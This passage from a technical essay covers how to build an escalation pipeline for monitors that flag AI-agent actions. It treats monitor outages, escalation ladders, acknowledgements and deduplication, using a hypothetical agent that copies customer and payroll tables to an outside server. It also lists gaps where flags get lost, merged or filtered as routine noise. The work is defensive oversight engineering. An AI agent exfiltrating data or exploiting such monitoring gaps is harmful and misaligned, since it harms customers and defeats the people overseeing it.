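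An ordinary block produces a notification and an entry in a list of recent blocks. Claude Code produces neither when the classifier's reply doesn't parse or a safety filter refuses the request to the classifier. When the classifier is unavailable to check a finished subagent (a helper that the main agent has started), Claude Code still delivers the subagent's report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. The note goes to the main agent, which is also a model, so a person may never learn that the check didn't happen.

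According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. After a denial, the agent must not try to get the same result another way. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, interrupt the turn. An escalation pipeline needs to record the same distinction, because a reviewer should treat a denial differently from a monitor outage.

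A verdict also covers only the action the monitor reviewed. Users can add small programs to Claude Code that alter an action just before it runs, and Claude Code can deny the action if one of these programs changed it after the server's review. A pipeline can get the same protection by comparing the action with the stored `input` immediately before running it.

### What monitor downtime costs

A monitor that is down 0.1 percent of the time is down for 8.8 hours a year. If the invented company blocks every action until it gets a verdict, all its agents stop for those 8.8 hours. If it lets actions proceed, about 73,000 of the year's 73 million actions run without review. The monitor would have flagged about 73 of these, three or four of them severe. Blocking stops all the agents for about 2.4 hours per severe action caught in time.

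If the pipeline stored the rows, the sweeper can submit them when the monitor recovers, and the 73 flags arrive late instead of being lost. The delay depends on the monitor's spare capacity. Suppose an outage lasts an hour and the monitor can then handle actions at twice the normal rate. If it keeps up with new actions and uses the rest of its capacity to process old ones in the order they ran, each old action gets its verdict about an hour after it ran. With only 10 percent spare capacity, clearing the backlog takes ten hours and the average delay is 5.5 hours. The sweeper should therefore submit the riskiest actions first.

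A late verdict can't bring back customer data that has left the company, but whoever receives it will know to revoke the agent's credentials and warn the customers.

Blocking only irreversible actions stops far fewer actions than blocking everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Codex ran 9,280 in the sandbox without review and sent 720 to an automated reviewer, which denied seven, close to the running example's rate of one flag in 1,000. If the invented company blocked only the 7.2% of actions that Codex sent for review, the monitor's downtime would block about 5,300 actions a year instead of 73,000.

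Those numbers overstate the saving in working time. If 1 action in 14 needs a verdict, an agent completes about 13 more actions on average before it has to wait. An agent with other work can switch to it, but one with a single task soon stops.

### The case against blocking

Blocking delays work, and an agent that stops mid-task can leave a system half changed. The bigger danger is that frustrated users will turn the check off. Trębacz and colleagues found that when Codex asked for approval too often, users switched to a mode with no enforced limits or approved commands they didn't fully understand. A "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command that began with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything.

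This evidence comes from people whom the software interrupted many times a day, so it may overstate the reaction to 8.8 hours of downtime a year. The reaction would also depend on how the downtime was spread. If it came as 1,050 interruptions of 30 seconds each, the agents could wait and people would barely notice, but a single outage lasting a whole working day would put great pressure on whoever could switch the monitor off.

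The company should plan for that pressure with a limited override. An on-call engineer could let one type of blocked action proceed for an hour, under her own name. The block would then return automatically. The software would still write a row for every action, so the sweeper could get the verdicts later. Without an override, someone is likely to disable the whole check in a hurry and forget to turn it back on.

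An advantage of blocking is that people notice the outage, because users complain within minutes when their agents stop. If agents carry on without a monitor, everything appears to work, so a company that chooses to proceed depends on the outage flag reaching somebody.

### Pausing when flags go unanswered

Reviewers, like monitors, can be unavailable. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for the Australian government, lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the failures that concern safety researchers. If severe flags are piling up unanswered, the company shouldn't let its agents take more actions that might need a reviewer.

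The pipeline can enforce this with a rule. If a severe flag goes unacknowledged for longer than a set time, such as one hour, agents can't start new irreversible actions until a reviewer acknowledges it, but they can continue other work. Waiting time is a better trigger than the number of waiting flags, because 20 flags may only mean a busy ten minutes, whereas an hour without an acknowledgement means that nobody is responding. The rule works whether the cause is a broken paging service, a wrong phone number or an exhausted reviewer.

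The software that writes the awaiting-verdict row can check the age of the oldest flag directly in the database, so the pause works even if every notification fails. Users whose agents have stopped will also ask why.

If the limit is too short, normal delays will trigger it. Assume that one reviewer is always on duty and acknowledges each flag when she starts on it. If she takes flags in order of arrival, the queue model used earlier gives a 1.8 percent chance that a flag waits more than an hour, so about 65 of the year's 3,650 severe flags would pass the limit by chance. If she always takes severe flags next, the chance that one waits more than t hours is

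ρ e^(−(μ − λₛ)t),

where λₛ = 0.42 an hour is the arrival rate of severe flags alone. Their average wait falls from 11 minutes to under four, and a severe flag would pass the one-hour limit by chance about once in 40 years. The order in which reviewers work therefore matters more here than the exact limit. A company with nobody on duty at night would need a different calculation.

One neglected flag can pause irreversible work across the whole company, and anyone who can trigger severe flags can cause a pause. Limiting the pause to agents that share the same group of reviewers reduces both problems. A reviewer could also acknowledge a flag just to let the agents resume work. A second, longer time limit for closing the flag would catch this.

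### Resuming without repeating

A held session may repeat work when it resumes. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, lets a developer pause a workflow mid-step to wait for a person. Its maker, LangChain, warns that the step restarts from the beginning when the person answers, so any code before the pause runs again.

Suppose one step issues a refund, pauses for a reviewer to approve closing the customer's account, and then closes it. LangGraph saves the workflow's state at the pause and stops the step by raising an exception. When the reviewer approves, LangGraph runs the step again from the top instead of resuming at the line where it stopped, so the customer gets a second refund. If the step repeats its question in a loop until it gets a valid answer, each reply causes all the earlier rounds to run again.

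Developers can avoid this by putting the pause first, or by moving the refund into a separate step that finishes before the pause. As with other workflow engines, a crash just before LangGraph saves the step can still cause it to run again, so the refund request should carry the action ID. If a separate system handles the approval, LangChain recommends submitting the job in one step, saving its identifier, and pausing in another. The resumed workflow can then look up the job instead of submitting it again.

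Claude Code takes a similar precaution when a server error or dropped connection cuts off a model's response. It retries many requests automatically, but not if the model has already completed an instruction to run a tool, because a retry could run the tool twice. Instead, it runs the completed instructions and continues from their results.

The situation may also have changed during a long hold. LangChain advises rechecking outside information such as prices, stock and policies before making a change. A reviewer who approves a payment on Monday morning may be looking at an invoice that a colleague paid by hand on Saturday. Approval should cover only the action the reviewer saw. In Codex, a user who overrides a denial allows one retry of that exact action, and the automated reviewer checks it again before it runs.

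## Reaching a person and getting an acknowledgement

The outbox and relay get a message only as far as a paging service, and the reviewer may be away from her phone. The pipeline therefore needs an acknowledgement from the reviewer herself, and a plan for when she doesn't send one.

### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) considered which parts of a computer system should make communication reliable. Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. A disk can misread the file, a program can garble it in memory, the network can drop part of it, and either computer can crash halfway. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only one of these failures, so the copying program still has to compare the finished copy with the original and try again if they differ. With that check in place, a more reliable network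 reduces the number of retries but doesn't affect whether the copy is eventually correct.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at MIT that checked data on every hop between gateways, the machines that joined the network's parts. Programmers assumed that these checks made transfers safe, but nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes it passed on, which corrupted some of an operating system's source files. The files' owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

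The same argument applies to confirmations. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed each message it delivered to a computer. Application programs had little use for this, because the computer could still fail before acting on the message. The sender needs to know whether the receiver acted, and only the receiver can report that, by replying "I did it" or "I didn't".

In an escalation pipeline, the receiver is a person. Saltzer and colleagues similarly treat the two speakers in a phone conversation as its endpoints, since a listener who misses a word can ask to hear it again. Moors argues in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* that mail servers may drop an email after accepting it, so the people at either end may still need to confirm that it arrived.

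Saltzer and colleagues note that some applications can do without the final confirmation if the receiving computer takes responsibility for getting the action done. The confirmation is still needed where the receiver may fail or refuse. A page to an engineer therefore needs the engineer's confirmation, because the paging service can take responsibility for placing the call but not for waking the engineer.

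Moors also says that most programs leave out end-to-end checks because the checks are a burden to build and errors inside a trusted machine are rare. Neither reason applies here. If acknowledging a flag takes five seconds, reviewers spend about 17 minutes a day acknowledging the running example's 200 flags. People also miss pages far more often than computers corrupt files.

Retries between machines are still worth having because they save time. The relay tries again 30 seconds after a failed request. Without that retry, a request lost in the network would go unnoticed until the reviewer's deadline passed, perhaps ten minutes later.

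### Which confirmation may stop the pages

A single flag can produce six confirmations on its way to a decision.

| Confirmation | What can still go wrong | Effect on further pages |
|---|---|---|
| The queue accepted the message | The queue loses it or deletes it as too old | Ends the retries of this copy; the next page stays scheduled |
| The paging service accepted it | The service is slow, or nobody is on call | Ends the retries of this copy; the next page stays scheduled |
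| The phone received it | The phone is silenced or in another room | None |
| A person opened it | She glances at it and forgets | None |
| A person took it on | She falls asleep or gets called away | Pauses the pages until a deadline |
| A person decided and closed the flag | The decision is wrong | Cancels the pages |

An acknowledgement pauses the pages, and only a decision cancels them permanently. The other four confirmations help an engineer find where a message got stuck, but none shows that anyone has taken responsibility.

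Some alerting products accept weaker evidence, such as an engineer having seen the alert, even though she may not have agreed to deal with it. A user of Atlassian's Opsgenie complained that it kept skipping the on-call person because the alert already counted as acknowledged or seen. Replying for Atlassian, Haller (2022) suggested repeating the escalation and clearing both states each time, and mentioned an open request for a way to avoid the "seen" state.

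Email read receipts have the same weakness. *Message Disposition Notification* (Hansen and Melnikov, 2017), the standard for these receipts, defines "displayed" to mean that the mail program showed the message to someone reading the mailbox, with no guarantee that anyone read or understood it. Mail programs may also ignore requests for receipts, and anyone can forge a receipt.

An acknowledgement should therefore require a deliberate action by a logged-in person. A link that acknowledges a flag as soon as it opens isn't enough, because many companies' mail filters open links to check them for malware. The link should lead to a page with a button that writes the reviewer's name and the time to the flags table. The page should also have an "I can't take this" button, which sends the "I didn't" reply from the end-to-end argument and lets the pipeline page the next person immediately instead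 of waiting for a deadline.

### What each channel promises

| Channel | How it can lose an alert | How it can repeat one | What the sender can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | A filter discards it after the server has accepted it | The connection breaks before the server's confirmation arrives | That a mail program displayed it, if the recipient allows receipts |
| Text message | The carrier reports delivery but the phone never gets it | The sender retries after a timeout | That the carrier, and sometimes the phone, confirmed it |
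| Push notification | The phone is offline and a later notification replaces it | A forwarding service hands it over twice | That Apple or Google accepted it |
| Chat | Nobody opens the channel | The sender retries after a timeout | That the chat service accepted it |
| Voice call | Voicemail answers | The sender retries after a timeout | That somebody pressed a key |

Email has the strongest written delivery requirements. *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), the standard for transferring mail, makes a server that replies "250 OK" responsible for delivering the message or passing it on. The server must not lose the message merely because it later crashes, and it must notify the sender if it can't deliver the message.

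The promise doesn't cover speed. After a failed attempt, the sending server should generally wait at least 30 minutes before trying again, and it should keep trying for at least four or five days. A flag raised on Monday could reach the reviewer on Thursday without any server breaking the standard. Klensin concedes that in practice servers drop unwanted mail without telling the sender, which he calls "extremely dangerous". A junk filter could easily misclassify 200 nearly identical automated messages a day as unwanted mail.

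Email can also arrive twice when the sender doesn't get the confirmation. Partridge (1988), in *Duplicate messages and SMTP*, found that some servers did a lot of work, such as looking up everyone on a mailing list, before confirming a message, which left several minutes for the connection to break. He thought this might be the second most common cause of duplicate mail on the internet. As with webhooks, his remedy was for the server to save the message to disk and confirm it before doing the rest of the work.

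In listing the limitations of texting 911, Vermont's emergency-call board described texting as a "best efforts" service that doesn't guarantee that a message will arrive in time, or at all (Route Fifty, 2013).

Delivery reports for texts are also unreliable. Twilio sends texts for other companies' software. According to its *What do the SMS statuses mean*, "delivered" means that the carrier and, where available, the phone have confirmed delivery. But its *SMS messages show the status "Delivered", but aren't showing up* warns that a message can have this status without having reached the phone. Twilio's *Delivery Receipts* also lists a "read" status, but only for apps such as WhatsApp.

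*Sending notification requests to APNs* describes Apple's push notification service as best-effort. If a phone is offline, Apple may keep a notification for up to 30 days, but it stores only one per app, which is usually the latest but isn't guaranteed to be. In the running example, an engineer who turns her phone off for an hour would miss about eight flags and later get a notification for only one of them. The paging app should therefore fetch the full list of open flags whenever she opens it.

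A successful push request gives little information about what happened on the phone. *Push notifications not received despite HTTP 200 from APNs*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, explains that a phone in a Focus mode can receive a notification without lighting its screen or showing a banner. Expo, whose tools help developers send push notifications, designed its service for at-least-once delivery, but only as far as Apple and Google. According to *From push notifications faq*, Expo's receipt records whether that handover succeeded.

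Chat lets a team discuss a flag, but a message in a shared channel has no owner, so each person can assume that someone else is dealing with it. A voice call goes to one person and can get an acknowledgement within seconds. Voicemail can also answer a call, so the pipeline should count only a key press as an acknowledgement. Calls are also the most disruptive option, so they are best saved for severe flags and for people who haven't responded to a quieter alert.

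### Turning a single action into a lasting condition

Most paging tools were built for infrastructure alarms. While a server's disk is nearly full, the monitoring software detects the problem at every check, a minute apart. If the first page gets lost, a later check can trigger another. The alarm ends when somebody frees some space.

If an agent copies the customer table at 02:10, there may be nothing left to detect at 02:11. If the pipeline sends only one alert and that alert is lost, no later check will produce another.

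*Repeating acknowledged escalations*, a guide from the alerting company incident.io, describes a setting that pages people again if they acknowledge an alert but don't fix the cause. The pages repeat only while the alert is firing, so the setting provides no protection if monitoring software treats the end of a suspicious action as the end of the alert.

The pipeline can solve this by checking whether a flag is still unacknowledged. That condition lasts until somebody acknowledges the flag, whereas "the agent is copying a table" stops being true within seconds. The flags table already holds most of the data needed for this check. Three more fields record who acknowledged the flag, when they did so, and when a decision is due.

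```
when a page is due for a flag:
  if the flag is closed:
    stop
  if someone has acknowledged it and the decision isn't due yet:
    check again when the decision is due
  otherwise:
    page the next person on the ladder
    check again when that person's deadline passes
```

These times replace the fixed 15-minute interval in the relay's `follow_up` function. A flag that nobody answers keeps producing pages, as a full-disk alert does.

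Settings that close alerts automatically would defeat this. Splunk's *Auto-resolve and pop-out-of-ack* describes a setting that resolves incidents after a chosen time. According to PagerDuty's *Incidents*, a service with more than 100,000 open incidents automatically resolves new ones after 24 hours, and administrators can't turn this off until the number falls. Automatic closure is reasonable for a disk alarm, because a disk that is still full can raise another alarm, but automatically closing a flag marks it as resolved even though nobody has made a decision about it.

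### Datadog's discarded pages

Datadog sells software that monitors servers and applications. On 10 April 2026, between about 9:42 and 10:38 a.m. US Eastern time, it failed to deliver notifications for customers in three of its regions. Its incident report, *Notifications to Pagerduty, VictorOps, Slack, Webhook, Microsoft Teams and OpsGenie* (2026), lists 11 affected destinations. The monitors kept evaluating customers' systems normally throughout, and Datadog lost no monitoring data.

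Datadog eventually sent most of the delayed notifications and planned to send the webhooks later. But it chose not to send the PagerDuty pages and Slack notifications that had queued during the outage, because they were "no longer actionable" by the time the service recovered.

This policy is sensible for server faults. If a page from 9:50 reports that a server has run out of memory, then by the afternoon either somebody has restarted the server or it is still failing and the monitor can detect that. Hundreds of old pages would only distract engineers from current problems. But the policy depends on customers setting their monitors to repeat an alert while a fault lasts. A monitor that sends alerts only when something changes might send no further alerts about a fault that began during the outage and continued after it.

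The policy would be harmful for flags. In the running example, about eight flags arrive in 56 minutes, and there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one is severe. If an agent copied a customer table at 9:50, the copy is still on the outside server in the afternoon, and the agent may still have the same access. An engineer can still limit the damage if the page arrives late, as with a late verdict, but not if the page is discarded.

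The pipeline can still discard old messages if it creates new ones from the flags table for as long as a flag is open. For example, a push notification can expire after ten minutes because the ladder will send another. A company that sends its flags through a monitoring product should therefore keep its own record of which flags are open.

The company also can't rely on the provider to announce an outage promptly. Datadog posted its first public notice at 10:54, 72 minutes after the failures began. PagerDuty's status page was similarly late during its 2025 outage. A missing acknowledgement can reveal an outage within minutes.

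### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a list of people to page in turn, with a deadline for each. The invented company could use the following one.

| Step | Person | Channel | Deadline, severe flag | Deadline, other flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On-call reviewer | Push notification and text | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| 2 | Deputy | Voice call | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| 3 | Team lead | Voice call through another provider | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
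| After 3 | Start again, and add the head of security | All of the above | 10 minutes a step | 1 hour a step |

Each escalation step has one owner. PagerDuty's *Escalation Policy Basics* warns that notifying too many people at once can confuse them about who owns an incident. When a deadline passes, the pipeline should page the next person and record them as the flag's new owner.

The deadlines have to allow for reviewers who are busy with another flag. Under the same assumptions as for the one-hour pause, with severe flags taken first, the queue model gives a 10 percent chance that a severe flag waits more than ten minutes, so a ten-minute deadline sends about one a day to the deputy. A five-minute deadline would send 26 percent. Some of those pages would be useful, since the deputy may be free, but one in four severe flags is a lot to send to someone who isn't the main reviewer. For other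 flags, a one-hour deadline sends roughly 2 percent, or four a day, to the deputy.

A severe flag completes two passes of the ladder in an hour. If nobody has acknowledged it by then, the rule from the previous section stops agents from starting new irreversible actions. The ladder and this pause should use the same clock, so that everyone on the ladder has had a chance to respond before it begins.

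Commercial escalation ladders usually end even if nobody has acknowledged the alert. PagerDuty allows up to 20 steps and nine repeats, after which the incident stays assigned to the last person and the notifications stop. With the company's three ten-minute steps and nine repeats, notifications for a severe flag raised at 22:00 would stop at 03:00. GitLab's handbook describes a shorter ladder for its support operations team, with ten minutes for each of two named people and five repeats, which ends after two hours.

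Products differ in what they do when the escalation ladder runs out. Datadog's *Escalation Policies* describes an option to mark the page as resolved, which would close a flag that nobody had acknowledged. PagerTree's *Escalation Policies* gives an example in which the alert moves to an executive team with its own ladder. This is better for flags because it contacts people who haven't already failed to answer. But the executives' ladder can also run out, so the pipeline should keep its own schedule and start a new pass whenever the provider's ladder ends.

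PagerDuty skips a step in the escalation ladder if the step's schedule has a gap, and if nobody is on call at any step, it doesn't create an incident. A relay that relies on PagerDuty accepting the request would then record the page as delivered even though no phone received it. The company can prevent this by ending the ladder with a named person instead of a schedule.

Correcting the ladder may not help a flag that is already stuck. PagerDuty copies the ladder when an incident begins and uses that copy until the incident ends, unless somebody reassigns the incident. An engineer who corrects the ladder would also have to reassign each open incident. A pipeline that runs its own ladder can avoid this by reading the current version at every step.

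The escalation ladder should get the same checks as other safety settings. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes machine-readable rules for AI agents, each of which allows an action, denies it or requires escalation. A program checks the rules for missing fields and contradictions before a company uses them. The company could store its ladder alongside these rules and have the program reject any escalation rule that lacks an owner, a deadline or a last resort.

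### When an acknowledgement lapses

An acknowledged flag can still go without a decision. Splunk describes incidents that people acknowledge in the middle of the night, or during a larger emergency, and then forget. Its software can return such an incident to the unacknowledged state after a set time and restart the escalation. PagerDuty has a similar timeout.

The company could let an acknowledgement lapse after 30 minutes. If review times vary at random around an average of five minutes, as the queue model assumes, about 0.25 percent of reviews last longer than 30 minutes. The lapse would interrupt a working reviewer about once every two days, and she could press a button to ask for more time. Each extension should also expire, so that a reviewer who falls asleep can't hold a flag indefinitely.

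After a lapse, Splunk's software restarts from the first step. If the on-call reviewer has fallen asleep, she gets another ten minutes before anyone else is notified of the flag. For severe flags, the pipeline should page her and the deputy at the same time and make the deputy the owner.

### The odds of getting no answer

Suppose each page has a 0.8 chance of getting an acknowledgement before its deadline. If the three steps are independent, the chance that all three fail is

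0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent.

In the running example, about 29 severe flags a year would go unacknowledged in the first pass. The pipeline keeps paging people after that, so these flags are delayed but not lost.

Now suppose all three pages go through one provider, which is down 1 percent of the time, and that an outage outlasts the first pass. The chance of no acknowledgement becomes

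0.01 + 0.99 × 0.008 = 0.018, or about 1.8 percent.

That is 65 severe flags a year, and the provider's outages account for more than half of them. A fourth page through the same provider lowers the figure only to 1.2 percent, and no number of extra pages can bring it below 1 percent. If the company instead sends two of the four pages through a second provider that is equally reliable and fails independently, the figure falls to

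(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04)² = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent.

This leaves about nine severe flags a year.

An outage rate of 1 percent means 88 hours of downtime a year, which is pessimistic for a large provider. At 0.1 percent, the total failure rate would be 0.9 percent, and unanswered pages would account for most of it. Other faults can also make all the steps fail together. A scheduling mistake can leave two hours a week uncovered, which is 1.2 percent of the time, and an expired password for the paging service blocks every page until somebody replaces it.

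People can be a shared point of failure too. Suppose the on-call reviewer is completely unreachable 10 percent of the time, perhaps because she is on a plane, and otherwise acknowledges eight pages in nine. Each page still has a 0.8 chance of success overall. If all three pages go to her, however, the chance that she answers none of them is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 0.101, or about 10 percent.

If three people are each unreachable independently of the others, the chance of reaching none of them is again 0.8 percent. Paging a second person therefore helps far more than paging the first one again.

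Channels that look separate may share equipment. A Datadog customer using PagerDuty, Slack and Microsoft Teams together on 10 April could still have received nothing on time, because the failure affected all three. Paging services with different owners both send iPhone notifications through Apple. A push notification, a text and a call to the same phone will all fail to reach the person if its battery is flat.

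The company should trace each channel from the flags table to the person and look for anything that appears on more than one path. At least one step on the ladder should have its own relay, provider and login, and should reach a different person on a different phone network. If the first provider returns an error, the pipeline can switch to this step immediately. If the provider accepts the page but doesn't deliver it, the sender gets no error, so the pipeline has to wait until the reviewer's deadline passes before switching.

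A ladder with these odds sends an average of 1.24 pages per flag on its first pass, or 248 pages a day for 200 flags. Most of the 48 extra pages go to people who haven't yet heard about the flag, but they and the relay's duplicates add to a reviewer's load, so the receiving end has to recognise repeats.

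## Handling duplicates without discarding the only copy

A duplicate filter can waste the reviewer's time by letting too many repeats through, or it can discard too much and lose flags that the rest of the pipeline recorded and delivered correctly.

### Four alerts that look alike

Suppose the coding agent copies the customer table to an outside server at 02:10, and the on-call reviewer then gets several nearly identical alerts on their phone. Alerts like these can have any of four causes.

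| Alert | Why it arrived | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The relay got no confirmation and sent the same page again | Discard it |
| Reminder | Nobody acknowledged the flag before the deadline | Ring the phone again |
| Second monitor | Another monitor also judged the 02:10 action suspicious | Keep both flags and show them together |
| Similar action | The agent copied the payroll table to the same server at 02:13 | Keep both flags and show them together |

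Software can safely discard only the copy, because the reviewer's phone already has everything in it.

A second monitor's flag is extra evidence. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen et al., 2026) compared ways of ranking security alerts on eight datasets, most of them from test networks with simulated users. The best single sign of a real attack was several different detection rules firing on one machine within about an hour. Ranking by this sign placed a real alert above a false one 87 percent of the time on average, compared with 72 percent for the severity level set by the rule's author. The next best sign was the number of alerts on a machine within a minute, whichever rules produced them. Even a burst of similar alerts is therefore informative, and a filter that merged them would hide the burst.

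Agreement between monitors is weaker evidence when they are nearly identical. Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) found in *AlertGuardian* that engineers at a large internet company had written overlapping rules that each produced a separate alert, such as two that detected when a program wasn't running. Two monitors built on the same language model may also agree because they make the same mistake.

If the sweeper has called the same monitor twice, the code for awaiting verdicts adds the second verdict to the existing flag. A different monitor's verdict should get its own flag ID, because it may concern another aspect of the action. For example, one monitor might flag where the data went, and another might flag the password the agent used. Both flags carry the same action ID, so the reviewer's screen can show them together.

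### Building the key

The filter compares each message's key, a short identifier, with the keys it has already seen. According to PagerDuty's *Event Management*, if an incoming event has the same key as an open incident, PagerDuty adds the event to that incident's log and doesn't send another notification. If the sender supplies no key, PagerDuty generates a new one each time, so every retry opens another incident.

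The flag ID is the right key for deciding whether to open a case (the record a reviewer works from), because every copy of a flag has the same ID and no two actions share one.

The filter that decides whether to ring a phone should use the flag ID plus a page number as its key. The flag ID alone is too broad because reminders carry it too. In the running example, one page in five goes unanswered, so if the filter discarded every later page about the same flag, 40 flags a day would get one unanswered page and no follow-up. Retries of a page share its number, and each new page on the ladder gets the next number. The relay has to save the number before sending the page so that it uses the same number after a crash.

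If each page's deduplication key is the flag ID plus a new number, PagerDuty opens a new incident for every page, and closing the flag must resolve all of them. A company that lets PagerDuty run the escalation ladder can use the flag ID alone until the ladder ends, then add a number when it starts another pass.

A key made from the agent's name and the rule it broke can hide a separate violation, though some companies might prefer it because it produces fewer incidents. With that key, the payroll copy at 02:13 joins the incident about the customer table. The reviewer closes the incident after dealing with the customer table and never learns about the payroll data.

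Such losses would happen regularly. Suppose the company has 50 agents and five rules, its flags are spread evenly over the 250 combinations, and each flag stays open for 16 minutes (11 waiting and five in review). The chance that a flag arrives while another with the same key is open is about

(200 / 250) × (16 / 1,440) = 0.9 percent.

That is about 650 flags a year, 32 of them severe. The real number would probably be higher, because an agent that does something suspicious often does it again within minutes.

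A deduplication key made from the alert's text can miss duplicates, because a language model may word its explanation differently each time it judges the same action. If the text comes from a fixed template instead, alerts about different actions get the same key and are treated as duplicates.

PagerDuty can merge flags even more broadly when it opens incidents from emails, because one setting opens a new incident only if the service has none open. If the reviewer starts on each incident immediately and closes it after five minutes, the share of flags that arrive while one is open is 0.69 / 1.69, or 41 percent. About 82 flags a day would then be added to an incident opened for a different flag, without a notification. Another setting merges emails with the same subject, which is safe if the subject contains the flag ID.

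### Grouping without merging

The reviewer's screen can still group related flags. Twelve flags from one agent can appear under a single heading, with a count of how many are open. Each flag keeps its own ID, and closing the group records a separate closure for each flag.

The "close all" button has to send the list of flags that were on the reviewer's screen when she pressed it. If it closes everything in the group, it will also close a thirteenth flag that arrived while she was reading the first twelve.

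Noise filters built for servers could hide repeated misbehavior by an AI agent. *AlertGuardian* describes a filter that learns which alerts occur constantly or at regular times, as part of a system that cut alert volumes by about 95 percent. To find these patterns, the filter replaces details such as a program's ID with a general label. This works for alerts about a server's nightly restart, but the filter would also treat alerts about an agent copying a customer table every night as routine noise.

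Past alerts are no help with many new ones. *SherAgent* (2026), a study of attack investigations, examined 596 alerts from security teams and found that more than half were of a kind not seen before. Hundreds of high-priority alerts a day still needed manual work after filtering and deduplication.

### The order of steps inside the filter

If the filter records a key as seen and then crashes before opening the case, it will discard the next copy, and the flag will be silently lost.

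Richardson's "Pattern: Idempotent Consumer" describes a program that records a message's ID and processes the message in one transaction. The ID is part of the primary key of a table of processed messages, so the database rejects a second insert and the program can ignore the duplicate.

The transaction can't include the phone call itself, so for pages the receiving program needs its own small outbox listing the calls to make.

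```
when a message arrives:
  begin
    insert (flag_id, page_number) into seen
    if that row already exists:
      roll back, confirm to the sender, stop
    open a case for flag_id, unless it has one
    insert (flag_id, page_number) into calls_to_make
  commit
  confirm to the sender
```

The program confirms duplicates as well, or the sender would keep resending them. If two copies arrive together, PostgreSQL makes the second insert wait until the first transaction ends. The filter then discards the second copy if the first transaction committed, or lets it through if the first failed.

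Ready-made filters may record a message's ID before processing it. Apache Camel's *Idempotent Consumer*, part of a toolkit for connecting programs, does this by default so that it can recognise copies of a message still in progress. It removes the ID if processing fails, but it can't do so if it loses power during processing. If the ID was already saved to a file, the restarted program will skip the next copy. Turning off this "eager" setting makes Camel record the ID only after success, but it may then process two copies at the same time.

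The current edition of Apache Camel's *Idempotent Consumer* also lets a developer have Camel pass duplicates on instead of skipping them. Camel marks each one as a duplicate, and an alert pipeline can use that mark to label it on the reviewer's screen.

### When the filter can't remember

If the filter can't reach its table of seen keys, or has deleted old keys, it should let the message through. In the running example, about eight flags arrive during a one-hour outage. If 1 percent of notifications are duplicates, the reviewer would get an extra alert in about one of every twelve such outages. A filter that held or discarded messages it couldn't check would delay or lose all eight flags.

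There is little reason to delete keys. Mail servers and webhook senders may keep retrying for days, so a copy can arrive that late. A year's 73,000 flag IDs, at 16 bytes each, take up little more than a megabyte before database overhead.

Some large systems save memory with a Bloom filter, a compact structure that always detects a repeated key but sometimes reports a new key as a repeat. Here, a 1 percent rate of such errors would discard two new flags a day, as many as a network that loses 1 percent of notifications. An ordinary cache that deletes its oldest keys is safer because its only error is to let some duplicates through.

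### How Alertmanager limits duplicates

Duplicates also arise when a company runs several programs that send notifications, so that alerts continue if one fails. Alertmanager sends notifications for Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system. Prometheus' *High Availability* explains how a cluster of Alertmanagers normally sends each notification only once.

Every member of the cluster receives every alert. The members sort their names alphabetically, and each waits 15 seconds for every member ahead of it in the list. With three members, the waits are 0, 15 and 30 seconds. The first member checks a shared notification log, finds no entry, sends the notification and then writes an entry, which the members pass to one another over the network. When the second and third members finish waiting, they find the entry and send nothing.

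Alertmanager writes the log entry after sending, so a crash between the two steps causes a duplicate 15 seconds later rather than a loss. The log doesn't block reminders, because a member sends again if the alerts in a group have changed or a set repeat interval has passed.

Suppose a network fault cuts the first member off from the other two. The first, now alone, is at position zero and sends a notification. The second moves up to position zero in its own group and sends one too, while the third finds the second's log entry and doesn't send. The reviewer gets two notifications. Prometheus calls this policy "fail open", which in alerting means "send anyway". When the network recovers, the members merge their logs and the duplicates stop.

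Each member can send without a vote, so notifications continue as long as one member is running. If the cluster required a majority before sending, three members cut off from one another would send nothing.

Alertmanager saves its notification log to disk but not the alerts themselves, because Prometheus regularly re-sends any alert that is still firing. If the whole cluster restarts, the record of sent notifications survives, but the open alerts are missing until they are sent again. A flag posted only once would be lost. The pipeline therefore has to keep posting each flag to every member of the cluster until a reviewer closes it. Posting to every member is necessary because the Prometheus documentation warns against load balancing traffic to Alertmanager.

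Grafana's *Configure high availability* describes the same preference in another monitoring product, which accepts duplicate or out-of-order notifications rather than risk sending none. A "closed" message can therefore arrive before the "open" one, so a reviewer's screen should read a flag's state from the flags table, not from the latest message.

By default, every Grafana server evaluates every alert rule, so evaluation continues if one server fails. A newer mode, still in preview, has one server evaluate the rules for all of them. This reduces the load on databases but leaves a brief gap in evaluation when that server fails.

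### How much work duplicates add

If 1 percent of notifications are duplicates, they add at most ten minutes to the running example's 16.7 hours of daily review and raise the average wait before a review begins by about 23 seconds.

Three notifiers cut off from one another would send 600 notifications a day, or 25 an hour. One reviewer can handle 12 an hour. If she treated every notification as new, her queue would grow by 13 an hour, and a day's notifications would take her 50 hours to review.

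Labeling duplicates helps more than adding staff. If the screen shows that a flag is already open and a reviewer needs ten seconds to dismiss the repeat, 400 extra notifications a day take about 67 minutes, so one reviewer can still keep up.

These figures depend on the five-minute review, which suits a quick decision about one action but may be too short for an investigation. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), based on a survey of security teams, reports that a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average, with a median near 45. Prophet sells software that investigates alerts, so it benefits from high figures. At 45 minutes a flag, two duplicates a day could waste an hour and a half if reviewers didn't recognise them.

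### Whether duplicates make reviewers less careful

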